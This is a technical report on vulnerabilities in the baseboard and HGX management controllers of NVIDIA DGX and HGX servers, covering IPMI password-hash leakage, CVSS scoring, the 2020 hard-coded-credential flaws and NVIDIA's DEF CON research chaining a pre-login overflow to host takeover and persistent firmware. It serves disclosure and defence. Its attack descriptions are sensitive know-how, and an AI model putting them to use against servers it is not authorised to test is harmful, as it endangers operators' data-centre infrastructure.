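# Vulnerabilities in the management controllers of NVIDIA DGX and HGX servers

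## How DGX and HGX servers are managed and how their flaws are scored

NVIDIA sells hardware for large AI systems in two main forms. A DGX is a complete server that NVIDIA designs and sells under its own name. An HGX is a board carrying several NVIDIA GPUs, often eight, which companies such as Dell build into their own servers. Both DGX and HGX servers contain small computers used only for management. The baseboard management controller (BMC) sits on the motherboard and lets an administrator run the server remotely. The HGX Management Controller (HMC) sits on the GPU board and manages the GPUs and the switches that connect them. The main server, with its processors and operating system, is called the host.

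Anyone with administrator access to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), including an intruder, can cut the server's power, replace its firmware and choose what it boots. Since 2020, outside researchers and NVIDIA staff have disclosed many flaws in these controllers.

### What a BMC does with the host switched off

*nvidia-pcm* (Singh, 2026), a paper on NVIDIA's BMC firmware, describes the BMC as an embedded processor that runs its own Linux-based firmware, independent of the host's operating system. It controls power, monitors hardware health, provides remote console access and manages firmware. On a GPU server it must also identify the exact hardware variant it is running on, since the number of GPUs, the cooling and the links between GPUs differ between models.

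The BMC can work while the host is off because it draws on a separate auxiliary power supply. According to Moore's *Lights Out*, a 2026 presentation on BMC security, the BMC starts when the server is plugged in, before anyone presses the power button. It then stays on until mains power is removed, whether or not the host is running. It has its own processor, memory, flash storage and user accounts, and no host software runs on it.

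This lets a technician recover a crashed server, or install an operating system on an empty one, without walking to the rack. It also hides the BMC from most security software, as NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* points out.

### How an administrator reaches it

The easiest way to use the management controller is through its web page. According to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, the manual page for the DGX B300, the administrator enters the BMC's address in a browser and logs in to a dashboard with sensor readings, logs, user accounts, power buttons and firmware updates. A menu item opens the remote console, or KVM (keyboard, video, mouse), which shows the host's screen and sends keystrokes to it. The BMC can also present a disk image from elsewhere on the network as though it were a CD in the host's drive.

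Scripts and fleet software mostly use one of two protocols, IPMI or Redfish. IPMI is older and carries short binary commands over network port 623. Redfish, a newer standard from the industry body DMTF, does the same work through web requests and is on by default in the DGX B300. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists the supported functions, including user accounts, BIOS settings, boot order, power caps and switching the server on or off. The two protocols share accounts, so an IPMI user with sufficient privileges can also use Redfish.

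The B300 manual page also lists ports for network monitoring, device discovery, time synchronisation and remote media. Each of these services adds another program on the BMC that handles network traffic.

NVIDIA advises customers to put BMCs on an isolated management network, which should carry only traffic to the controllers, and never to expose them to the internet. How easy this is depends partly on whether the BMC has a dedicated network port or shares the host's port, a distinction Moore makes. With a shared port, the BMC sits behind whatever firewall rules someone wrote for the server, perhaps without knowing the BMC was there. The DGX B300 has a dedicated BMC port, which the customer connects to a network of their choice.

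The BMC can also be reached from the host. On the B300, an administrator can set up an internal network link and send Redfish requests from the operating system to the BMC. Redfish still requires a username and password on that link, but IPMI has weaker protection. Moore points out that the internal IPMI channel carries no authentication from the host side, and that in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, commands arriving on it run with administrator rights. NVIDIA's instructions for the B300 use the same channel to let a user with root privileges on the host change the BMC's network address without a BMC password. An attacker who has already broken into the host may therefore have a route to the BMC that no network firewall covers.

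### From the management network to the GPUs

An eight-GPU DGX has two main trays. In the DGX B200, the motherboard tray holds the processors and the BMC, and the GPU tray holds the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect them, and the HMC, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*. The earlier DGX H100 and H200 also have these two trays, and NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* has a separate firmware package for each.

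To install new GPU firmware on a DGX B300, an administrator logs in to the BMC over the management network, uploads the package, and names the HGX board as its destination. NVIDIA gives one target for the whole GPU tray, so the destination is the same whichever part the update is for. The administrator also gets the tray's sensor data by requesting it from the BMC.

A fault listed in NVIDIA's firmware changes for the B300 illustrates the HMC's role. When a network device on the GPU tray responded too slowly while the HMC was detecting hardware, the HMC never created a record for it, so the device's temperature, power draw and firmware version were missing from Redfish.

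An intruder on the management network can therefore try to reach the BMC, and through it the HMC. What the intruder can do on the HMC depends on how far it trusts the BMC. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw in HGX and DGX systems of the GB200, GB300 and B300 generations (a CVE number is the public identifier of a single disclosed vulnerability). Someone with administrator access to the BMC could use the flaw to become an administrator on the HMC as well. NVIDIA evidently intends the two sets of rights to be separate. It has also blocked some reset commands on the HMC, citing security reasons.

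The GB200 and GB300 systems fill a rack with 72 GPUs and have more controllers. Each compute tray has a BMC and an HMC, and NVIDIA ships a separate firmware bundle for each. The DGX GB300 release notes list the firmware that starts the host's processors in the HMC's bundle, along with the GPU firmware (NVIDIA, 2025). On the eight-GPU B300, that host firmware belongs to the motherboard tray. The NVLink switch trays, which connect the GPUs across the rack, also have a BMC, with its own manual (NVIDIA, 2025).

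### Who supplies the controllers in DGX and HGX machines

NVIDIA supplies both the BMC and the HMC in a DGX and publishes their firmware. Customers therefore rely on NVIDIA for fixes to either controller, even where another company wrote the code.

In an HGX machine, the server maker supplies the motherboard and its BMC, and NVIDIA supplies the GPU board with its HMC. Dell's BMC is called iDRAC, and Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on the HGX H100 describes updating NVIDIA's board through it. According to the article, iDRAC keeps running when the host is off but leaves the GPU board out of its inventory, so an update can fail because the board appears to be absent. Lenovo likewise directs customers of its GB300 rack to the host BMC, by web page or Redfish, for inventory, settings and firmware updates.

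The owner of an HGX server therefore has to follow security notices from both NVIDIA and the server's maker. Dell is responsible for fixing a BMC flaw in its own machines, and the flaw may never appear in an NVIDIA bulletin. A flaw in the HMC can affect servers from every maker that uses the board. Two machines with identical GPUs may run unrelated BMC firmware, so "an NVIDIA server" is a poor description of what is at risk.

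### Which firmware runs where

NVIDIA has used two families of BMC firmware in these machines, AMI MegaRAC and OpenBMC. MegaRAC is a commercial product from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server makers use. OpenBMC is a Linux distribution for management controllers. Mills, in *OpenBMC Support for Redfish*, dates the project to 2014 or 2015 and its move to the Linux Foundation to 2018. NVIDIA's public documents don't consistently state which firmware each system uses, so for several models the firmware family is an inference.

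| System | BMC firmware | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 | AMI MegaRAC | Stated in a 2023 vulnerability record |
| DGX-2 | AMI | Stated in a 2020 vulnerability record |
| DGX A100 and DGX Station A100 | AMI MegaRAC SP-X | NVIDIA's March 2023 bulletin |
| DGX H100 and H200 | Probably AMI MegaRAC | Implied by NVIDIA's account of its research |
| DGX B200 | Not public | NVIDIA's firmware guide names no supplier |
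| DGX B300 | Probably AMI, product unknown | AMI labels in Redfish responses |
| DGX GB200 | NVBMC, based on OpenBMC | NVIDIA engineer's paper and public source code |
| DGX GB300 | Probably the same as GB200 | Version names |

The older models are the best documented. NVD's *CVE-2023-25505 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database sourced from NVIDIA, describes a flaw in the DGX-1's AMI MegaRAC BMC. *CVE-2020-11487* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, attributes another flaw to AMI firmware on the DGX-1, DGX-2 and DGX A100.

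For the A100 generation, NVIDIA's own security bulletin from March 2023 is more exact. NVIDIA's bulletins list flaws, their scores, and the affected and fixed versions. This one, copied in the vulnerability database Vulners, covers three flaws that AMI had reported in MegaRAC SP-X. NVIDIA fixed them on the DGX Station A100 and promised a fix for the DGX A100 by May. It listed the DGX-1 and DGX-2 as not vulnerable, so products that share a supplier do not necessarily share every flaw.

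The H100 appears to run AMI's BMC firmware, but this is less certain because NVIDIA does not state it directly. In an article illustrated with the BMC dashboard of a DGX H100, NVIDIA writes that its researchers examined a commonly used BMC firmware package, names AMI as the vendor, and says the firmware is widespread in the industry, "not just in NVIDIA systems". The H200 shares the H100's firmware package, so the same inference applies to it.

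Labels in the B300's software interface suggest that its BMC runs AMI firmware. NVIDIA's sample Redfish responses contain a vendor section marked "Ami", and the command that turns on virtual media has AMI in its name. The BMC also uses the Redis database, which NVIDIA's researchers had found in the AMI firmware they studied, but Redis is so common that this is weak evidence. None of this identifies the AMI product or its version.

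NVIDIA switched to firmware based on OpenBMC for its rack-scale machines. Singh describes NVBMC as NVIDIA's OpenBMC-based firmware distribution and gives a GB200 configuration file as an example of what its image contains. Public code supports this description. A copy of the OpenBMC source tree hosted by Google has an NVIDIA section for the GB200, and OpenBMC's start-up code for the same machine checks whether an HMC is present. For the GB300, NVIDIA lists BMC version GB200Nvl-25.08-9 and HMC version GB200Nvl-25.08-B. The shared prefix suggests that the firmware on both controllers derives from the GB200's, and therefore from OpenBMC.

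Less is public about the HMC on the eight-GPU boards. *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train* (Larabel, 2024) reported that NVIDIA used OpenBMC for its high-end AI servers, but did not distinguish between the two controllers. NVIDIA's specification for out-of-band management of the eight-GPU Hopper board would probably settle the matter for the H100 generation, but NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists it only by its number in NVOnline, the company's portal for partners.

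In *NVIDIA's OpenBMC Contributions and the Road Ahead*, Kodihalli, who leads the OpenBMC architecture for NVIDIA's platforms, describes the company's recent shift from keeping private patches towards developing in the shared OpenBMC code. This shift lets more outsiders inspect what NVIDIA runs, but it also makes a flaw in the shared code more likely to affect both NVIDIA and its competitors.

### A password leak in the IPMI standard

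One weakness, CVE-2013-4786, affects all these firmware families because it comes from the IPMI 2.0 specification. Without logging in, an attacker on the network can obtain the data needed to guess a BMC password offline.

When a client logs in over IPMI, it and the BMC each prove that they know the account's password without sending it. The client first opens a session, then sends a username and a random number. The BMC replies with a random number of its own and a code, which it computes like this:

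code = HMAC(password; session numbers, both random numbers, BMC identifier, requested role, username)

HMAC is a keyed hash function that nobody can run backwards to get the key. Anyone with the key and the inputs can compute the code. Here the key is the password. The client checks the code to make sure it is talking to the real BMC, then sends its own proof.

The flaw is that the BMC sends its code before the client has authenticated. An attacker can break off the exchange at that point with the code and every input to its formula except the password. They can then guess passwords on their own hardware, computing the code for each guess until one matches. The BMC records no failed logins, so the guesses don't trigger a lockout. NVIDIA notes that the attacker needs a valid username, and confirms that the AMI firmware it examined still had the flaw.

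A BMC maker cannot fix this and still follow the standard. Moore also points out that, under the specification, the BMC needs the actual password to compute the code, so it cannot store only a one-way hash, as a well-designed login system would. The controller therefore stores every IPMI password in recoverable form. Anyone who can read the BMC's files and the encryption key, which is usually on the same board, can read the passwords.

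The severity of the leak depends on the password. Some older HPE servers shipped with passwords of eight random digits. Moore estimates that one GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. The DGX B300 requires passwords of 13 to 20 characters. Thirteen random letters and digits allow about 2 × 10²³ combinations, far too many to search, but a dictionary attack could still find a 13-character password made of ordinary words. IPMI and Redfish share accounts on the B300, so a password recovered this way would also work for Redfish.

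The flaw remains common. In his 2026 scan of the public internet, Moore got an IPMI response from 40,634 machines, and 24,129 of them (59%) returned a password hash. Inside corporate networks, 61,817 of the 72,996 controllers that answered IPMI (85%) did the same. These counts cover equipment from dozens of vendors and give no separate figure for NVIDIA's.

### How CVSS 3.1 turns a flaw into a number

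NVIDIA's bulletins from this period rate most flaws with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the incident-response association FIRST maintains. The base score runs from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw and what the flaw lets them do. A scorer picks a value for each of eight metrics, and each value except the one for scope corresponds to a fixed number.

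| Metric | Choices and their weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27; if scope changes, Low 0.68 and High 0.50 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged or Changed; selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) impacts | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

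For a BMC, a Network attack vector means the attacker can attack over the management network. Local usually means the attacker already has a session on the host or the controller. Low privileges mean an ordinary user account, and High privileges mean an administrator account. The three impacts cover reading data, altering it, and stopping the system from working.

The calculation starts by merging the three impacts:

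ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

With scope unchanged, the rest is:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, to a maximum of 10

With scope changed, the exploitability formula stays the same, with the higher privilege weights, and the other two become:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), to a maximum of 10

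In both cases the scorer rounds the result up to one decimal place, and a flaw with no impact scores 0.

With scope unchanged, impact can contribute up to about 5.9 points to the score and exploitability up to about 3.9. A flaw that only an administrator can use loses roughly two-thirds of its exploitability points compared with one that needs no account, but it keeps all of its impact points. BMC flaws that require an administrator's password can therefore still get fairly high scores.

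Scope is the metric most open to judgement here. A scorer marks it as changed when a flaw in one component does damage in another that is under a different security authority. Whether a BMC and its host count as one authority or two is debatable, because the BMC controls so much of the host. In the March 2023 bulletin that Vulners copied, NVIDIA marked scope as unchanged for all seven flaws it described as BMC flaws. The scores would have been higher if NVIDIA had treated the host as a separate authority.

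NVIDIA lists the choices behind each score in abbreviated form, such as AV:N for a network attack vector or PR:H for high privileges, so readers can recalculate it with different assumptions. This is useful because NVIDIA warns in the same bulletin that its risk assessment is an average across many kinds of installation. The risk is higher than that average for a server whose BMC is open to the whole office network, and probably lower for one on a well-kept management network.

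## Nine flaws found by outside researchers in 2020

On October 28, 2020, NVIDIA disclosed nine flaws in the AMI firmware on the BMCs of the DGX-1, DGX-2 and DGX A100. Five outside researchers from SCADA StrangeLove, a project that mainly studies industrial control systems, had found them while studying the security of machine-learning infrastructure. *NVIDIA DGX machine learning servers vulnerabilities* (Quant, 2020), a post on the project's blog, credits Sergey Gordeychik, Denis Kolegov, Maria Nedyak, Roman Palkin and Anton Nikolaev.

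### How the researchers came to DGX controllers

The same five people ran a project called AISec, which looked at the software and servers around machine-learning models rather than attacks on the models themselves, such as poisoned training data. In their 2019 talk *Machine Learning Implementation Security in the Wild*, Kolegov and Nikolaev reported that a huge number of machine-learning interfaces were open to the internet. Most had no authentication or access control, and owners had left default passwords in place. The systems they searched for included the BMCs of the DGX-1 and DGX-2, along with training tools, databases and medical imaging software.

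They began with Shodan and Censys, two search engines that index devices connected to the internet. A tool they had written, Grinder, merged the results from both, ran further checks on the machines, and looked up known vulnerabilities and exploits for them. The group published its search queries, an interactive map and statistics by product and vendor.

Gordeychik said that finding "a number of vulnerable servers online" triggered the research, according to Threatpost's *NVIDIA Patches Critical Bug in High-Performance Servers*, which gives no count. Kolegov and Nikolaev reported more than 300 exposed hosts running Kubeflow, a tool for managing machine-learning jobs, but these were not necessarily DGX servers. The research therefore shows that some owners had exposed their controllers, but it doesn't establish how common the mistake was.

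Gordeychik presented the work at Code Blue, a security conference in Tokyo, where he demonstrated how an intruder could tamper with DGX servers used for tasks such as medical imaging and face recognition. An attacker could reach an exposed BMC over the internet, or could take over one server, get from there to its BMC, and use the management network to attack the rest of the data centre. "If you have access to OOB, it is game over for the target," he wrote, referring to out-of-band management. This claim goes further than the flaws alone support, since the intruder would still need a weakness or a password that worked on the other controllers. On a network of identical DGX servers, though, the most serious of the nine flaws would have provided one.

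### The critical flaw: credentials built into the firmware

CVE-2020-11483 scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The AMI firmware contained hard-coded credentials, which are login details that a manufacturer builds into the software. Unlike a default password, which an owner can replace during installation, hard-coded credentials normally stay until the manufacturer ships new firmware, and the owner may not know they exist. An attacker who extracts them from one copy of the firmware can try them on every machine that runs the same version.

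The choices behind the score appear in Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-12635 · Nvidia+1 · Nvidia Dgx-1+2* (2020), an entry in a security company's vulnerability database. The attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges and no action by a user. Scope is unchanged, and all three impacts are high. "No privileges" may seem odd for a flaw that involves logging in, but the attacker needs no account of their own because the firmware supplies the credentials. The calculation is:

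ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

This is the maximum for unchanged scope. With changed scope, the score would have been 10.

MITRE's *CVE-2020-11483* (2020), the official record, uses NVIDIA's wording, which mentions only elevation of privileges and information disclosure. NVIDIA did not identify the account, the service that accepted it or the rights that came with it, but the score's three high impact ratings imply that an attacker could read and change most of what the BMC held and stop it working. Kolegov and Nikolaev had already shown default credentials for the DGX-1's BMC in 2019, but the published descriptions don't establish whether CVE-2020-11483 covers the same ones.

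Threatpost lists the DGX A100 among the models vulnerable to this flaw, but Positive Technologies lists only the DGX-1 and DGX-2. SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors* is consistent with the shorter list, reporting that only one of the nine flaws, a different one, affected the A100.

### The other eight flaws

NVIDIA rated five of the remaining flaws high, two medium and one low. In CVSS 3.1, medium means a score from 4.0 to 6.9, and low means a score from 0.1 to 3.9. According to SecurityWeek, all nine flaws affected the DGX-1, but only some affected the DGX-2.

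| CVE | Flaw | NVIDIA's rating | What an attacker needs besides access to the BMC | Possible gain | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-11483 | Hard-coded credentials | 9.8 | The credentials, from any copy of the firmware | Higher privileges, information | DGX-1, DGX-2 |
| CVE-2020-11484 | Exposed password hash | 8.4 | Administrator rights | Password hash | DGX-1 |
| CVE-2020-11487 | Hard-coded RSA key, weak ciphers | 8.2 | The key, from any copy of the firmware | Information | DGX-1, DGX-2, DGX A100 |
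| CVE-2020-11485 | Cross-site request forgery | 8.1 | A logged-in user who opens a hostile page | Information, code execution | DGX-1 |
| CVE-2020-11486 | Unrestricted file upload | 8.1 | Not clear from the public descriptions | Code execution | DGX-1 |
| CVE-2020-11615 | Hard-coded RC4 key | 7.5 | The key, from any copy of the firmware | Information | DGX-1 |
| CVE-2020-11488 | Unchecked firmware-signing key | Medium | Local access | Information, code execution | DGX-1, DGX-2 |
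| CVE-2020-11489 | Default SNMP passwords | Medium | The default values | Information | At least DGX-1 |
| CVE-2020-11616 | Weak random numbers in IPMI software | Low | A way to predict the numbers | Information | At least DGX-1 |

Like the critical flaw, two of the others involve secrets built into the firmware, but these are encryption keys instead of login details. RSA uses a public key and a private key, and it is secure only if the private key stays secret. If the private key is part of the firmware, anyone who has the firmware has the key. The mention of weak ciphers in CVE-2020-11487 suggests that the key protected network connections to the BMC. If so, an attacker could impersonate the controller or perhaps decrypt an administrator's traffic. The key was also only 1,024 bits long, half the usual minimum today.

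RC4, the cipher in CVE-2020-11615, uses the same key for encryption and decryption, so anyone who finds the key in the firmware can read whatever the BMC encrypted with it. NVIDIA did not disclose what data the BMC encrypted this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11615* (2020) lists the flaw under hard-coded credentials, the same category as the RSA key flaw.

The DGX-1's BMC was vulnerable to cross-site request forgery because it did not adequately check whether a user had meant to send a request. If an administrator logged in to the BMC's web page and then opened a hostile website in another tab, that site could make the browser send the BMC a request with the administrator's session attached, and the BMC could carry out the attacker's command. Positive Technologies' *Nvidia · Nvidia Dgx · CVE-2020-11485* lists information disclosure and code execution as possible results. NVIDIA said that exploiting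 any of the nine flaws required network access to the BMC, but here the administrator's browser can provide that access. Isolating the management network therefore gives less protection if administrators browse the web from the computers they use to reach it.

The upload flaw, CVE-2020-11486, let an attacker place files on the BMC that its software might then process automatically. NVIDIA scored it 8.1, but INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11486* (2020) lists 9.8, the same score as the critical flaw. A score of 9.8 implies that the attacker needs neither an account nor a user's help. NVIDIA evidently assumed some further obstacle or a smaller effect, but it mentions neither in its description.

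NVIDIA gave the higher score to CVE-2020-11484, which let an administrator obtain the hash of a BMC user's password. It scored the flaw 8.4, while INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11484* (2020) gives 4.9. The formula produces 4.9 when an administrator can read secret data over the network but cannot change anything. A read-only flaw that requires administrator rights cannot score above 6.8, even with changed scope, so NVIDIA must have counted harm beyond the disclosure or assumed that the attacker needed fewer rights than its description states. The lower score looks closer to the practical risk. An administrator already controls that BMC and would mainly use the hash to recover a password that also works elsewhere, and the IPMI password leak, CVE-2013-4786, already gave similar material to attackers with no account.

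CVE-2020-11488 was rated only medium, but it affected the check that should keep unauthorised firmware off the controller. The manufacturer signs firmware with a private key, and the BMC verifies the signature with the matching public key. This works only if the BMC confirms that the public key belongs to the manufacturer, which the firmware on the DGX-1 and DGX-2 did not do. In principle, an attacker could sign altered firmware with their own key and supply the matching public key.

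CERT.hr's *CVE-2020-11488* (2020) records this as a local attack and scores it 4.6 under CVSS 2, an older version of the scoring system. The score is modest partly because the attack requires local access. But CVSS scores each flaw separately, so the figure doesn't account for the hard-coded credentials that both models also had. An intruder who used those credentials to gain enough rights might have installed firmware that remained after an owner wiped the host's disks. None of the published accounts describes anyone doing so.

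The last two flaws are simpler. Older versions of SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network devices, use a "community string" as a shared password. The DGX-1 shipped with default strings, which Kolegov and Nikolaev had shown in their 2019 talk. NIST's *CVE-2020-11489* (2020) classes this as an insecure default setting. An owner who knew about the strings could presumably have changed them without waiting for new firmware. The other flaw, CVE-2020-11616, was in JSOL, a package that implements IPMI. Its random number generator was not strong enough for cryptography, so an attacker might have been able to predict secret values.

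### Bulletin 5010 and the fixes

NVIDIA covered all nine flaws in security bulletin 5010. According to its list of bulletins, NVIDIA released this one on October 28, 2020 and updated it on November 3. A revision on December 1 added the fixed version for the DGX A100.

| Model | Fixed BMC version | When NVIDIA listed the fix |
|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 | 3.38.30 | October 28, 2020 |
| DGX-2 | 1.06.06 | October 28, 2020 |
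| DGX A100 | 00.13.16 | December 1, 2020 |

The DGX-1 fix seems to have existed before the disclosure. NVIDIA's *Version 20.10.2*, the release notes for a DGX-1 firmware package, lists BMC version 3.38.30 and describes the change as "Security enhancements and updates". The package's file name includes 201005, probably a build date of October 5. If NVIDIA released the package soon afterwards, customers could have installed the fix about three weeks before the disclosure, though the notes gave little indication that it was urgent.

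DGX A100 owners had to wait for a fix, but only for the hard-coded RSA key. NVIDIA first expected to release the update in the second quarter of 2021 and advised them to restrict BMC access to trusted management networks in the meantime, but the update came sooner. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 20.11.3* describes a BMC update with security enhancements and refers readers to bulletin 5010. The number in its file name, 201124, suggests a date of November 24. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2020) lists three fixed versions, of which only 00.13.16 is not for an older model. NVIDIA revised the bulletin about five weeks after disclosure, although it had forecast a wait of five months or more for the update.

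INCIBE's entry for the RSA key flaw is outdated. It was last modified on November 12, 2020, and lists every BMC version for the DGX A100 as vulnerable, so an owner who relied on it alone would conclude that no fix existed.

### AMI's code in other makers' servers

Gordeychik told Threatpost that NVIDIA used a BMC board from Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese hardware manufacturer, and that the board ran AMI's software. Because other companies made the board and the faulty firmware, NVIDIA "had to push several vendors to get a fix", he said.

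Quant names twelve other companies whose products appeared to have the same problems: Quanta, IBM, Lenovo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Mikrobits, NetApp, ASRock Rack, ASUS, DEPO Computers, TYAN, Gigabyte and Gooxi. The list is tentative. It comes in a postscript that begins "Looks like", and it does not match individual flaws to products or give affected versions.

Some of the nine flaws may not have come from AMI's common code. The default SNMP strings that Kolegov and Nikolaev showed for the DGX-1 refer to Quanta, which suggests that Quanta chose them. A company that used AMI's firmware on its own boards could have set different strings and still had the flaws in the underlying software.

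AMI told SecurityWeek that an outside security firm it had hired to audit its firmware found the vulnerabilities before NVIDIA reported them, and that AMI had developed patches and distributed them to customers. It gave no dates for the audit or the patches. AMI's customers include board and server manufacturers, which must each add the patch to their own firmware before server owners can install it. AMI's statement is therefore evidence that manufacturers had access to fixes, but not that all twelve passed them on. Neither AMI nor the researchers published a date for any other maker's fix.

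Owners of those other servers would also have had trouble finding the flaws in a vulnerability database. The CVE descriptions name NVIDIA DGX servers as the affected products. INCIBE files the firmware under Intel in the machine-readable product lists that automated scanners use to match software with known flaws. A search for an ASUS or Gigabyte server would not have matched those entries, even if the server ran the same AMI code.

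## NVIDIA's own researchers and the A100 and H100 bulletins, 2022 to 2024

Outside researchers found the 2020 flaws, but NVIDIA's own staff found most of the BMC flaws the company disclosed from 2022 to 2024. NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's BMC firmware and wrote working exploits for nine.

Two members of the team presented the work on August 12, 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Breaking BMC* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023) outlined a chain of about a dozen bugs. An attacker who knew only that IPMI was on in a remote BMC could use the chain to put malicious firmware in the chip that the server boots from. NVIDIA later described individual flaws in a blog post, which *Enhancing Data Center Security* (Pinkston, 2025) covered on June 5, 2025.

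### How the team studied the firmware

The team did not have AMI's source code. According to NVIDIA, the team reverse engineered the firmware from a device image, working out what the program does from its machine instructions. This is slow, but anyone with a copy of the firmware can do it, including an attacker. The team could also run its exploits against NVIDIA's products to see which were vulnerable, and again after a patch to check that the patch worked.

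Tereshkin and Zabrocki identify the firmware as AMI MegaRAC but describe the server only as NVIDIA hardware. It was probably a DGX A100, because NVIDIA's December 2022 bulletin credits their team with finding 15 BMC flaws in that model. NVIDIA's blog post does not match the 18 vulnerabilities to CVE numbers, so any match has to be inferred from similar wording.

### Usernames and passwords

An attacker first needs a valid username to use the IPMI password leak, CVE-2013-4786. The team found a way to get one by timing the BMC's responses.

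When someone tried to log in, the BMC compared the submitted username with a stored one and stopped at the first character that differed. A guess with more correct characters at the start therefore took slightly longer to reject. By measuring the difference, an attacker could work out the name one character at a time. For a name of eight lowercase letters, this cut the number of guesses from about 200 billion to at most 208, although each guess had to be repeated to average out network delays.

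This matches CVE-2022-42288, which NVIDIA scored only 5.3 in its December 2022 bulletin. A username is of little use by itself, and CVSS doesn't account for what an attacker might do with it next. Here, the username let the team exploit the IPMI leak and then guess the password from standard word lists.

The firmware also stored passwords insecurely, keeping them encrypted in a Redis database with the encryption keys beside them. The team found an interface that could query this database, used the keys to decrypt the passwords, and obtained the login details of every BMC user. IPMI requires the BMC to keep passwords in a recoverable form, but it does not require the BMC to make them available through an interface.

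The closest match in the bulletin is CVE-2022-42284, which NVIDIA scored 6.2. It concerns passwords stored "in an obfuscated form in a database accessible by the host". "Obfuscated" is a weaker term than "encrypted" and probably more accurate, because the key is stored in the same place. If an owner uses one administrator password for a whole fleet, an attacker who reads it from one BMC can access every BMC in the fleet.

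### An interface to a running program's memory

Another interface let a user with BMC credentials read and change the memory of the IPMI server, the program that handles IPMI commands. The interface did not check the location or amount of memory requested. Such a feature may help a developer find a bug, but on a finished product it lets a user rewrite a running program.

The team used it to find and switch on a hidden setting, which enabled a file download function that the BMC does not normally offer. By combining this function with a path traversal flaw, which lets a request reach files outside the intended folder, the team could retrieve sensitive files, including the one that stores the password hashes for the BMC's Linux system.

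CVE-2022-42278 describes the memory interface in almost the same terms. NVIDIA scored the vulnerability 7.2, assuming that the attacker was an administrator. The team had already shown how an attacker might guess an administrator password, which weakens that requirement as a barrier.

### A buffer overflow before login

An attacker could exploit the most direct flaw without a password. While reviewing the login code, the team found that it passed text to a logging component, which copied it into a fixed-size area of memory without checking its length. Text that was too long overwrote adjacent memory. Immediately after the copy, the program called a function at a stored address, so an attacker who overwrote that address could choose what the BMC ran next. The team's exploit used this to take full control of the program and run its own code.

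Programmers have known about this kind of error for decades, and modern systems have several defences that make it harder to exploit. NVIDIA lists five that the firmware lacked:

| Missing protection | What it normally does |
|---|---|
| Non-executable stack | Stops the processor from running instructions in an area meant for data |
| Stack cookies | Put a known value beside the data, so the program can detect an overflow and stop |
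| Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) | Moves code and data to different addresses, so an attacker cannot predict them |
| Control flow integrity | Checks that the program jumps only to permitted places |
| Sandboxing | Limits what an attacker can reach after taking over one program |

The absence of these protections probably matters more than any single bug, because they make many overflows harder to exploit, including ones nobody has found, while a patch for one overflow fixes only that one. The missing ASLR had also helped the team with the memory interface, because the IPMI server's code was at the same address each time.

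It is unclear which CVE covers the overflow. Two plausible candidates are CVE-2022-42272, an overflow in the A100's IPMI code, and CVE-2023-25528, an overflow in the H100's web server. NVIDIA scored both on the assumption that the attacker needs no account.

### From the BMC to the host

With full access to the BMC, the team looked for ways into the host. It found two, and tried both on real hardware.

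One attack used the remote console, which works during start-up, before the operating system asks for a login. The team used it to change the options that the bootloader passes to the operating system when it starts the operating system, which gave them a command prompt on the host without a host username or password. An owner might have noticed, since changing these options normally means restarting the server.

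Secure Boot was off on that machine. NVIDIA says turning it on would not have been enough, because an attacker with the remote console can open the settings for the host's UEFI (the modern form of BIOS) and turn it off again. A password on those settings prevents this. The host's disk was also unencrypted, so the team could read everything on it, including firmware images left over from earlier updates. These included the original BMC firmware, which the team then studied in more detail.

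The other route went through the flash chip on the motherboard that stores the server's start-up firmware and its settings. The team found an interface through which the BMC could read and write this chip directly, and used it to change the stored settings and disable Secure Boot without the console or the settings menu.

A UEFI password would probably not have prevented this, because it protects the menu and not the chip. Disk encryption would have protected the files from someone who only read the disk, but not necessarily from someone who altered the firmware and waited for the server to unlock the disk. The chain described by Tereshkin and Zabrocki ends with malicious firmware in the chip, which remains after the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system.

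CVE-2022-42275 appears to cover the same access to the flash chip from the opposite direction. In NVIDIA's description in the December 2022 bulletin, which Vulners copied, the attacker is the host, which can write to the chip through the BMC's IPMI code without authentication and so bypass Secure Boot. An intruder on the host could therefore use the BMC to make changes that the host's own protections were meant to prevent.

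NVIDIA scored this flaw 7.7, with scope unchanged. That is a debatable choice, because the flaw is in the BMC and the damage is to the host's firmware. With scope changed and every other value the same, the score would be:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.76

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.52

Base score = 1.08 × (5.76 + 2.52) = 8.93, which rounds up to 9.0

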